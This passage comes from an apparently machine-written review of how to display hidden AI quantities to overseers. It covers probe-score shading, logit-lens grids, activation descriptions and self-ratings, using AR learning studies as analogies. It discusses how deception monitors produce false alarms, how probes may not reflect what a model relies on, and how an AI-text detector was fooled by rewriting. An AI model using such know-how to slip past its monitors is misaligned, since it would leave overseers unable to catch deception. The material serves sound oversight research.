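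Some of the evidence for the explanation comes from eye tracking. Thees and colleagues tracked students' eyes during the tests before and after the laboratory work, and noted what each student looked at last before moving to the next question. After the laboratory work, students who had used the grid looked last at the circuit diagram less often and at the wording of the question more often. This pattern did not change for students who had used the overlay. The researchers suggest that the grid group had paid more attention to the numbers and less to the circuit while experimenting. This would fit the group's weaker results on unfamiliar circuits, but nobody tracked the students' eyes during the experiments.

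The matching questions may have felt more familiar to the grid group. Students read a description of a circuit and chose the right set of measurements from four tables, and the grid group had spent the session looking at measurements in a table. Familiarity cannot fully explain the grid group's advantage, though, because the tablet experiment used similar questions and the grid gave no advantage there.

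### The headset's narrow view

The HoloLens could draw images only in a small window in the middle of the wearer's view. A student sitting at the bench had to turn their head to see all the readings, and the problem grew with the number of components. The tablet could show all the readings at once because the whole circuit fitted into the camera's picture. A simpler explanation for the headset overlay's poor result is therefore that part of it was always out of view.

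The contrast between the two experiments supports this explanation. The readings were scattered over the circuit in both, but the overlay did worse than the grid only when students could not see all the readings at once. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. Students rated the headset's usability at 75 out of 100 and the grid's at 88, whereas the tablet overlay and its grid both scored close to 89. Students may also have been less used to wearing a headset than to holding a tablet. Finally, the tablet experiment excluded students whose subjects dealt with circuits, while the headset experiment recruited engineers.

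Thees and colleagues think that scattering the readings made comparison harder and that the headset's narrow window made it harder still. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group a tablet overlay that shows the whole circuit and another group the same overlay cropped to the headset's window. A headset with a wider view will solve the problem if the narrow window is the cause, but no headset will solve it if the cause is scattering.

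Monitoring software on an ordinary screen also gives the overseer a narrow window. A transcript of several hundred sentences does not fit on one screen, so an overseer reading scores marked on the text sees only a few at a time and has to scroll to compare them with the rest.

### Showing what a robot can see

In the circuit experiments, the obvious place to display a reading was on the component it came from. The choice is less obvious when a hidden quantity describes one thing but a person needs it to judge another. For example, a robot's field of view is a property of its camera, but a person working with the robot wants to know whether a particular tool on the table falls within that field.

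People often misjudge what a robot can see. A person can see across more than 180 degrees, while the camera of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, covers about 54. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) asked 41 people wearing a newer HoloLens to assemble a toy aeroplane with Pepper's help. The parts and tools lay on a table in front of the robot. When participants needed an item, they asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves.

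The headset showed either no indicator or one of four, which differed in how far they were from the robot's eyes. The first made the eye sockets look deeper, so that they seemed to restrict the view to the correct angle. The second put blocks beside the eyes. The third extended panels from the sides of the eyes down to the table, and the fourth placed blocks on the table at the edges of what the robot could see.

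| Indicator | Correct judgements | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 24 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s | 25 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 23 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.6 s | 23 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s | 20 |

The most accurate indicator was the one on the table, next to the objects that participants were judging. With blocks beside the robot's eyes, participants had to imagine a line from its head to the table and work out which side of the line a screwdriver was on. With blocks on the table, they didn't have to do this. It seems more useful to display a quantity like this one where the person makes the judgement, even if the quantity comes from somewhere else.

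The percentages come from few judgements. Each participant tried the first three conditions in the table but only one of the last two, and made a single judgement in each. The 95% is 19 people out of 20, and the 81% is 17 out of 21. Wang and colleagues tested whether accuracy with each indicator was better than guessing, but did not test the differences between indicators. Participants also saw the panels or the table blocks last, after the most practice, although the researchers never told them whether their judgements were right. Accuracy did not perfectly follow the order from eyes to table either, since participants judged more accurately with the deeper eye sockets than with the panels. Wang and colleagues suspect that people found the sockets easy to interpret by thinking of their own eyes.

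Accuracy varied a good deal, but workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, stayed between 20 and 25 out of 100 in every condition. The researchers think the judgement was not demanding enough for workload to vary.

A transparent headset can add light to a scene but cannot block it, so participants could still see objects behind the panels. Some mistook them for beams showing what the robot could see, when the panels actually marked what it could not see. Participants who judged wrongly with the panels had an average confidence of 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.3 to 5.6 for wrong judgements in the first three conditions, though the 6.5 comes from only four people. An overseer could make the same kind of confident mistake with a coloured transcript by taking dark shading to mean "checked and safe" when it meant "suspicious".

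Participants took about five seconds longer to understand the table blocks than the panels. Some needed time to work out how the blocks related to the robot, because nothing connected the blocks to its eyes. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend linking an indicator at the task to its source when speed matters.

### Reviews and the trouble with comparing media

Other research on AR looks more favourable. A 2019 meta-analysis by Garzón and Acevedo, cited by Altmeyer and colleagues, found that AR improved learning by a medium-sized amount (d = 0.68). *The impact of augmented reality on cognitive load and performance*, by Buchner, Buntins and Kerres, reviewed 58 studies that measured cognitive load. Most used AR to help people assemble something or carry out a task, such as surgery or navigation, and only 13 used it to teach facts and concepts.

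Those studies contained 48 comparisons between AR and another medium, usually a screen or paper:

| Result with AR | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Better performance, with lower or equal load | 27 |
| Better performance, with higher load | 3 |
| Lower load, performance not measured | 3 |
| No difference | 8 |
| Performance no better, or worse | 7 |

This count doesn't reflect how large each study was or how big a difference it found. It also hides large differences between devices. In all four studies that compared AR glasses with images projected onto the object, projection led to better performance with equal or lower load. In another study, people who saw instructions for making an espresso in AR glasses took longer and found the task more demanding than those who heard the instructions, read them on paper or saw them on a screen.

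Buchner and colleagues object to this style of research, which they call media comparison. A study that gives one group a headset and the other a paper manual changes where the information appears, but also the device, how people control it, how new it feels and often the instructions. If the headset group does better, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Researchers have made this objection to studies of educational technology since the 1980s.

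Buchner and colleagues prefer studies that keep the technology the same and change one feature. They found 20 of these, and in 11 the added feature improved performance without raising load. Several of the successful features guided attention. In one study, visual cues in AR glasses worked better than written text in the same glasses. Results like this are more useful to display designers because they identify what to change.

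By that standard, the experiments in this section vary in quality. The tablet experiment with circuits comes close to isolating position, since both groups had the same device, dials and live readings. The headset experiments changed the device along with the layout. The robot experiment used one headset throughout and varied only what it displayed, so it bears most directly on where to put an indicator. The same objection will apply to tests of AI monitoring tools. Comparing a new dashboard with plain logs would show whether the whole dashboard helps, but not whether its overlays do.

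### Spatial ability

Average results can hide differences between people. One possible source of these differences is spatial ability, which includes imagining how an object would look if rotated. An overlay might mainly help people with low spatial ability, by showing them what they would otherwise have to imagine, or it might mainly help people with high spatial ability, because they have mental capacity to spare for the extra images.

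Altmeyer and colleagues looked for these patterns in data from the tablet experiment, the headset experiment and the one with children. In the tablet experiment, students who did poorly on a test of mentally rotating cards reported less extraneous load with the overlay than with the grid. In the headset experiment, students who could remember only short strings of digits reported more extraneous load with the overlay, which fits the idea that headset users had to keep readings in mind while they turned their heads. Neither ability changed how much the display affected learning.

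These findings are fragile. The researchers ran 28 tests of this kind across the three experiments, and two were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Each appeared on only one of the two questionnaires students completed about their cognitive load. The researchers call the results possible trends because the samples were too small for this type of analysis.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle it. In *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*, Leins, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had 71 people program an industrial robot arm to pick up a workpiece and put it down elsewhere. Half used the arm's normal control panel with instructions on a tablet. The others wore a Meta Quest 3, a headset with a much wider view than the HoloLens. It drew arrows at the arm's joints to show how they would turn and marked the planned path in the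 air. The researchers rebuilt the panel's controls inside the headset to keep the two versions as similar as possible.

On average, the overlay had no statistically significant effect on extraneous load or usability. People with the headset finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for the others, but the researchers did not test this difference or measure what people had learned. Among those using the normal panel, people with better spatial ability reported less extraneous load and found the system easier to use. Among those with the headset, neither relationship was significant, which Leins and colleagues take as a sign that the overlay made up for weaker spatial ability.

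However, a significant relationship in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Each extra point on the 20-point mental rotation test was associated with a drop in extraneous load of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for people using the panel and 0.05 for people using the headset. The researchers did not test whether these drops differed because they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably.

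## Laying out a language model's internal measurements

In the circuit experiments, the obvious place for an overlay was above the box that held the resistor. A language model's activations have no visible form, and an overseer normally sees only text. A designer therefore has to decide what a hidden quantity refers to before placing the two together.

### Text, grid or graph

The text is a natural place to show measurements because it is what the overseer has to judge. Software can shade each token according to its probe score, so the overseer sees at once which words the score concerns. But each token can have only one shade, while a model with 60 layers produces 60 activations per token. The designer has to choose one layer or combine several, and the overseer can't tell combined layers apart. Shading also doesn't show the cause of a high score, which may be thousands of words earlier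 because an activation can depend on any earlier token.

A grid with one row per token and one column per layer gives every activation its own cell. A reader can follow one token across the layers and see where a prediction changes. But a long run would need hundreds of thousands of cells, and text is hard to read with only one token per row.

A graph represents parts of the computation as points and the influence of one part on another as arrows. It can show how an early step contributed to a later one, which shaded text cannot. But the points have no natural place on a screen, so the drawing software sets their positions. Unless it keeps them in the order of the text, the reader loses track of the sequence of events, much as students did when the steps of a process appeared in labels scattered across a picture of a synapse.

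Overseers read the text anyway, but they have to learn to read the grid and the graph. Putting a score in a grid cell reduces searching only for overseers who already think in layers and positions. Everyone else has one more display to match to the text.

Even when measurements are shown on the text, the right place for them can be unclear. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, calculate scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts its reply. The scores are meant to predict the character of the reply, so someone judging the reply would probably want them beside it, just as people working with the robot Pepper did best with markers on the table. The researchers put their marker under the user's message instead, because they wanted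 people to learn how their own messages change the model.

### Shading the words

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1.5 and 1, the total would be 2 and the score 0.88. The software then gives tokens with higher scores a darker background.

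A shade doesn't show what the software responded to. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents a detector that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The detector takes activations from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a mix of learned features, produces 16,384 features per layer. Another language model reads snippets in which a feature is active and describes the feature in 20 words or fewer.

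The same model checks each description by using it to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 documents. The researchers keep the feature only if the predictions agree well enough with the true values. The detector then bases its verdict on a weighted sum of the remaining features. This filtering doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. On one collection of unfamiliar texts, a version of the detector scored 92.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while an ordinary detector built on the same model scored 75.2.

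The detector can explain a verdict by listing the features that contributed most to it, with a description of each. In a version for academic peer reviews, one entry might read "the word 'thorough'". That feature appeared in about 79,700 AI-written reviews and 9,600 human ones. The list doesn't show where each feature occurs in the document, but a designer could add that by shading the tokens that activate it.

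Readers could then misjudge how much each shaded word contributes to the verdict, because the detector uses only each feature's strongest activation in the document. A review that used "thorough" ten times could have ten shaded words, but nine of them would add nothing to the verdict.

The tests in the paper's main text are all automated and involve no human readers. In one, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite AI-written documents to remove the features on the detector's list. After three rounds, the detector changed its verdict on 60 to 100% of the documents. When the model was asked only to make the text sound human, the verdict changed on at most 8.7%. The lists therefore seem fairly complete, but only an experiment with people could show whether they help a teacher recognise a false accusation.

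*NotAI.AI* (2026) describes another text detector that ranks the features behind its classification. It lists evidence for AI authorship separately from evidence for human authorship. Another panel subtracts the contributions of chosen features from the total. For example, if the total is 2.0 (a probability of 88%) and the chosen features contributed 1.5, the panel shows the remaining 0.5 as 62%.

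The panel calculates the 62% by subtraction alone and does not rerun the detector, so the detector might have reached a different score without those features. The interface prints this warning next to the adjusted score, following the split-attention advice, so that readers don't have to remember it from a help page.

### A panel beside the conversation

Some hidden quantities describe a whole conversation, so no single word is the right place to display them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, TalkTuner, which shows users what a chatbot's activations imply about them. Its probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To take a reading, the software adds a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe to the activation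 at that sentence's last token. Neither the user nor the chatbot wrote that token, so a panel beside the chat is a reasonable place to show the result.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each used a plain chat, one with a panel showing the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and one where they could also change those estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, a ten-day Maldives itinerary shrank to eight days. Participants liked the panel, but the study was designed to gather reactions and did not test whether another layout would work better.

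Two later studies from the MIT Media Lab tested panels that describe the chatbot instead of the user. The earlier one, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half saw a sunburst, a circular chart with a wedge for each trait the instructions were likely to produce. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, produced similar chatbots and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

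The group with the chart did report more trust in the chatbot afterwards, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the group without it. But they had also started out slightly more trusting, and trust changed by similar amounts in both groups, so the chart may not explain the gap. If it does, the chart made people trust the system more without changing how they supervised it, which should concern anyone designing displays for overseers.

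The 2026 study used a chart that changed during the conversation. For each trait, the researchers calculated a direction, v, by subtracting the average activation when the model expressed the opposite trait from the average when it expressed the trait. The score for a new activation, a, is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. With v = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 25 = 0.4. The software then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

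Karny and colleagues decided that one chart could not show both the current state and its history. They kept the sunburst for the current state and added a panel that plots one trait turn by turn. Clicking a turn scrolls the chat to that message and restores the sunburst from that moment. After each turn, the interface also highlights the trait that has changed most since the previous turn. This makes sudden jumps easy to notice, but a trait that shifts slightly every turn may never be highlighted.

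In the experiment, 246 participants each chatted with two chatbots for ten minutes, the first time without any display. For the second conversation, 81 again had no display, 85 had a static sunburst, and 80 had the full version. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on six traits. The main measure was the gap between these ratings and the trait scores averaged over the conversation. The gap was smaller with either display than with none (d = 0.36) and smaller with the full version than with the static sunburst (d = 0.32).

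These results are less impressive than they sound, because the correct answers were the display's own scores. People who could see the scores gave ratings closer to them. As the researchers point out, participants had to combine scores from many turns rather than copy one, but that makes the experiment a test of reading and remembering the display. One participant ignored the panel, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy. The replies did read as supportive, but the empathy score was negative on every turn, so the rating counted as a large error. Whether the participant or the score was wrong depends on how well the score reflects the model's behaviour.

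The full version also differed from the fixed chart in that it updated, showed history, highlighted changes and linked to the chat. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these features, so it does not establish that linking scores to the transcript helps.

### The grid of layers and positions

The logit lens turns an activation into words by applying, after earlier layers, the step that normally produces the model's predictions after the last layer. The step first calculates the scores W·h, where h is the activation and W is the model's own table of weights, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these values for all tokens. If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

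Researchers usually draw the results as a heatmap, with the most probable token in each cell and a colour for its probability. The words in a row are predictions of the next token, not descriptions of the token at the start of the row. They are approximate readings of an unfinished calculation, and later layers may overwrite them.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how people without a background in AI research cope with this display. They began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who ran the logit lens from a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished the tutorial found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One tried a list of gendered word pairs ending in "pilot" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before another word became the top prediction. But the students could not tell how general such findings were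 and struggled to connect the heatmap to the model. Ten of the 13 described themselves as "not at all" or only "slightly" familiar with heatmaps. Several were also confused that the model makes a prediction after every token of the prompt, which ordinary chat software hides.

PatchLens, the resulting tool, keeps the grid but adds arrows showing the path through the layers. Clicking a cell lists the tokens that rank highest there and dims the cells that could not have influenced it. The grid fits 8 to 12 layers on a screen, but the largest model available has 126, so users can skip or fold layers.

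Users can also change the computation with a technique called activation patching. For example, a user can open one grid for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and another for "The Colosseum is in the city of", then drag a cell from the first grid to the same layer of the second. The software reruns the second prompt with the copied activation. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change for this pair of prompts. The result appears in a third grid with the same layout, so the user does not have to learn another kind of chart.

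The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that teaches how language models are built. Of 61 people with no formal background in AI, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer:

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a knowledge test (out of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
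| Mentioned trouble operating the tool | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

The knowledge result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 2.78 questions for PatchLens to an advantage of 0.34, so PatchLens could be noticeably worse or about as good. A quarter of the gap comes from one question that used the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start.

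The difference in mental demand is clearer (p = 0.009). If one person were picked at random from each group, the PatchLens user would be more likely to give the lower rating, by 38 percentage points. This doesn't show that the grid is an easy display, because the tools taught different material and PatchLens used far fewer technical terms. Its users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but answered 57% of the questions correctly compared with 67%. They may have reported lower demand partly because they had less to learn. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people who are shown a mechanism also have to learn the display, which fits the complaints about operating the tool.

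### Graphs and descriptions in words

An attribution graph covers one prompt and usually one predicted token. Software finds the features that are active while the model processes the prompt and estimates how much each contributes to later features and to the prediction. For example, if a feature for the Eiffel Tower has a strength of 2.0 and each unit adds 0.3 to a feature for Paris, the arrow between them has a value of 0.6. If the Paris feature has a total strength of 0.8, the Eiffel Tower feature accounts for three-quarters of it.

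These graphs are high in element interactivity. A reader can learn little from an arrow without knowing what the two features it connects represent and how it compares with the other arrows that lead to the same point. A graph could help an investigator who wants to know what led to a suspicious prediction they have already found. It would be a poor way to find such a prediction among 12,000 tokens, because each prediction would need its own graph.

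Descriptions in words are easier to read. Some are the labels that the text detector gives its features. Others come from giving a second language model the activation itself and asking what information the activation contains. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) review several ways of doing this in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*. One is to train the second model to write descriptions from which software can reconstruct the activation, and another is to train it on questions with known answers. They warn that the second model may invent content, and that words such as "believes" and "wants" encourage readers to treat statistical patterns as intentions.

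Verbal descriptions are also poor measurements, because an overseer can't tell from two descriptions that both mention deception which activation was more extreme. They also take up too much space to cover a whole run, since describing each of 12,000 tokens in 15 words would take 180,000 words. They would suit a few selected passages better.

A label can also be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the sample texts only after "Hello", the label will probably include just the name. When they informally checked some of their own labels, about half were almost perfect, and the others tended to cover cases in which the feature was not active.

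Graphs and descriptions derived from activations are mainly tools for specialists, as are most other interfaces to model internals. Huang and colleagues classify 11 of these interfaces by what the user can do (inspect, steer or edit), which internals they expose, what those internals represent and what the interface is for. Only TalkTuner and the two interfaces from the MIT Media Lab are for lay users. The creators of the MIT interfaces include two people who also worked on the classification. Most of the others serve expert auditors and safety researchers. The user studies in this section, however, tested students and members of the public. An overseer of AI agents has more in common with an auditor, so the interfaces with the most evidence were designed for a different kind of user.

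### A harmless run with 120 shaded tokens

Suppose an overseer is reviewing a run of 12,000 tokens, divided into 40 turns of 300 tokens each, in which the agent has done nothing wrong. The display shades every token whose probe score passes a threshold, and 1% of harmless tokens pass it. The overseer will see about 12,000 × 0.01 = 120 shaded tokens, all of them false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently, the chance that a turn had none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 38 of the 40 turns would contain some shading. Real false alarms would probably cluster around certain topics, so more turns would have no shading and some would have more of it.

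Now suppose that one sentence of 20 tokens really is deceptive and the probe flags 16 of them. The run has about 136 shaded tokens, of which 12% are genuine. The overseer needs to know where the problem is, how strong the signal is, and whether it is unusual. Three formats answer these questions differently:

| Question | Token shading | Ranked list linked to the text | Summary for each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
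| Where? | On the exact words, once the overseer has scrolled to them | One click away from each entry | Somewhere in the turn |
| How much? | Roughly, from the darkness or density of the shading | A number for each passage | A number for each turn, which long turns dilute |
| Compared with what? | Other words on the same screen | Other passages on the list | Every other turn in the run |

The list works only if it ranks sentences by a suitable measure. The deceptive sentence, with 80% of its tokens shaded, would come first or close to it in a ranking by share of shaded tokens, but could end up below dozens of false alarms in a ranking by highest single token value. The list also has top entries even when nothing is wrong, so an overseer who always investigates the first five will then investigate five harmless sentences.

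The longer a turn is, the less one deceptive sentence changes the turn's summary. In a 300-token turn, about 3 tokens (1%) are shaded if the turn is harmless and about 19 (6%) if it contains the deceptive sentence, a difference that would stand out on a chart. In a 3,000-token turn, the figures would be about 30 (1.0%) and 46 (1.5%), and the overseer could easily miss the difference.

Shading is better for mapping, and lists and summaries are better for comparing, so a display could link all three. The overseer would pick a turn from the summary, then pick a sentence from the list and read the shaded text around it. It would also help to print the expected number of false alarms beside the total, because an overseer who reads "136 shaded, about 120 expected" can see that most of the shading is probably false alarms. These recommendations come from arithmetic and the circuit experiments, and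 they still need testing with overseers.

### How much detail to show

A designer also has to decide how finely to divide the scores: a number for each token, a few shades, or a single label for the whole turn. More detail gives the reader more to understand the system with, but also more to process. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe this trade with a formula from information theory. The best simplified version of some information is the one that maximises

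I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The original information in full detail |
| Y | What the person needs to know |
| Z | The simplified version that the person sees |
| I(Y; Z) | Informativeness: how many bits of information about Y remain in Z |
| I(X; Z) | Complexity: how many bits of information about X remain in Z |
| β | The price of one bit of complexity, which the designer chooses |

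Suppose an overseer is looking at one of eight equally likely turns, four of which are suspicious. X is which turn it is, and Y is whether it is suspicious. A display that gives every turn its own label contains three bits about X, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one of eight turns. It also contains one bit about Y. A display with just two labels, "suspicious" and "normal", contains one bit about each. With β = 0.2, the detailed display scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, and the simple one scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A display that labels every turn the same scores 0. It becomes the best choice only if β is above 1, when a bit of complexity subtracts more from the score than a bit of understanding adds.

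Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. They used reward functions, which define how much an automated agent gains in each situation. Participants saw a five-by-five grid, coloured to show one to eight regions with similar rewards. They ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the route that would collect the most reward, and rated their workload. The researchers measured distortion instead of informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible guess of the rewards from the coloured regions. They also made some grids with misleading regions so that complexity and distortion could vary separately.

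Fifty-one people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 45. In a grid with random rewards, higher distortion was correlated with worse rankings (−0.83) and worse routes (−0.68), and higher complexity with higher workload (0.53). In a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, the results for understanding were similar, but the correlation between complexity and workload was weaker (0.23) and not statistically significant. It was significant when the researchers analysed both grids together. In a second experiment, with 47 people and rewards that depended on colours, complexity was again correlated with workload and distortion with worse rankings, but distortion did not predict route quality. The researchers suspect this was because the pictures were more complicated.

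That exception points to a limit of the formula, which measures how much information a display contains but not where the information is. Eight labels contain the same number of bits whether they appear beside their turns or in a separate table, but the table requires more searching. The formula could help a designer choose the number of shades for probe scores, but not decide whether to put the shades on the text.

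COGAM, a method that Abdul, von der Weth, Kankanhalli and Lim published in 2020, estimates the load from a chart's drawing by counting its "cognitive chunks", the visual pieces a reader has to take in. The researchers checked this count against people's reading times. COGAM explains a model's predictions with line charts and keeps the number of chunks within a limit by replacing some complicated curves with straight lines. In their tests, it could reduce cognitive load without making the explanation less accurate. Shaded transcripts would need a new count, because a reader may have to scroll through 40 turns to find a word, which a line chart doesn't require.

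## Whether the displayed number is accurate and how readers use it

The students who built circuits had reliable sensors, so the researchers only had to find out which layout helped students understand the readings. Research on instruction generally assumes that the material is true and therefore counts a layout as better when people absorb more. An overseer of an AI agent can't assume that the displayed numbers are accurate. When a probe score is wrong, a layout that clearly links it to a sentence may also make the error more convincing.

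### Measured, computed and self-reported numbers

Software can measure an internal quantity from the model's activations, as with a probe score, or compute it from the model's outputs, as with a token probability. The agent can also report the quantity, by writing "90% sure" or ticking off an item on its task list. A dashboard may show all of these as similar-looking percentages.

A probe on a model's activations can disagree with the model's stated answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a language model that had to judge whether conclusions were logically valid. It answered "yes" every time and was right exactly half the time. Yet when a probe on its activations scored one valid and one invalid conclusion, it would score the valid one higher 96% of the time.

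Much of this information was also available without a probe. Before answering, the model gives "yes" and "no" each a score. If "yes" leads by 5 points for valid conclusions and by 2 for invalid ones, the model always answers "yes", but the size of the lead still distinguishes them. In the experiment, the lead was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one about 89% of the time. A number measured from activations is therefore not always much better than one computed from outputs, although both were far better than the model's stated answer.

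### What a probe score can establish

A probe can detect information that the model does not need. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models on strings of brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed opening one. In the string ([{}]), the depth, or number of open brackets, is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after each symbol. Probes estimated depth from the models' activations, and in harder versions of the task their estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. But when the researchers removed the part of the activations that the probe used, the models closed brackets just as accurately.

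The models depended instead on attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. The models had only two layers, and further tests suggested the attention step makes some use of the information the probes had found. Even so, a successful probe does not establish what the model relies on.

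*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe seldom changed the model's behaviour. Switching off features chosen partly from data on when they were active changed it nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

An overseer can use a probe as an alarm if its scores rise whenever the agent deceives, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what the probe detects. But in that case the overseer can't use the score to explain what the agent did, and the alarm may fail on a new kind of task where the scores no longer rise with deception.

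Interpretability papers often leave the assumptions behind their causal claims unstated. In activation patching, the technique that turned "Rome" into "Paris" in the example above, researchers infer from a changed answer that the copied activation matters. This assumes that copying it has not opened a route to the answer that the model would not normally use. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten interpretability papers stated such assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a good result on some test as support for a causal claim without saying why the result would identify the cause, and three more did so to some extent.

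Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. This result means little because the coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would not appear. The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and do not claim they are typical.

In 2025, Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. The active features that a panel lists for an agent therefore depend partly on the size of autoencoder its designers chose.

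### Descriptions that sound right

A verbal description of an activation can be fluent but wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on 9 March 2002. A description of the corresponding activation might say only that an award ceremony took place, or it might give the wrong host or date. A reader without the original text would probably notice the vagueness but not the false detail.

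They tested several methods of description on texts of up to 64 tokens. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best existing method scored 0.45 out of 1 on questions about the gist and 0.53 on questions about details, although it answered nearly every question. Their own method scored about 0.62 on both. It first reconstructs the text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. Readers can also inspect the reconstruction, but it can still be wrong.

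*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggests that false details may appear because the describing model draws on its own knowledge and not on the activation. If so, a description of an agent's "plan" could be the describing model's guess about what agents usually do in that situation.

A description may be inaccurate even if software can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that trains a system to write descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test in which researchers started one of these systems from deliberately bad descriptions, such as the claim that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, 99.3% of its statements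 were still implausible, but it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a system that had started from sensible guesses. The words can evidently work as a code between the two halves of the system without meaning what a reader takes them to mean. The test used a fairly small model, and larger ones might behave differently.

### What a model's self-ratings measure

Self-reports are the easiest hidden quantities to display because they require no access to activations. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested whether they are informative. At each turn of a ten-turn conversation with a simulated user, a small Llama model rated a state such as its happiness or interest from 0 to 9. Martorell compared these ratings with the outputs of probes for the same states, applied to the part of the conversation that preceded the rating question.

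The printed ratings contained little information because the model kept repeating the same few numbers. Martorell therefore calculated an expected rating by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected rating is 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 6.7. If the probabilities shift to 45%, 30% and 25%, it rises to 6.8, but the model's most likely answer is still 6. The rank correlations between these expected ratings and the probe scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction also shifted the ratings, so the connection was causal.

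A larger analysis by Martorell, covering eight models, is much less encouraging. It compared the models' ratings of their own states with probe scores from before and after they were asked for a rating. Asking the question changed the state that the probes measured, and the ratings mostly matched the changed state. A rating was often more closely associated with the probe for a different state than with its own. The models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) nearly as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). Among the sizes tested, up to 27 billion parameters, larger models did not give ratings that better reflected the state they were asked about.

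Martorell acknowledges that the probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state, and cites research in which emotion probes responded to any character's emotions. A deception probe with the same weakness would give a high score when an agent summarised somebody else's fraud. The study covered moods, so it does not establish how well agents report confidence or intentions. But it gives overseers reason to be wary of interrupting an agent to ask how sure it is and then recording the answer as its confidence before the interruption.

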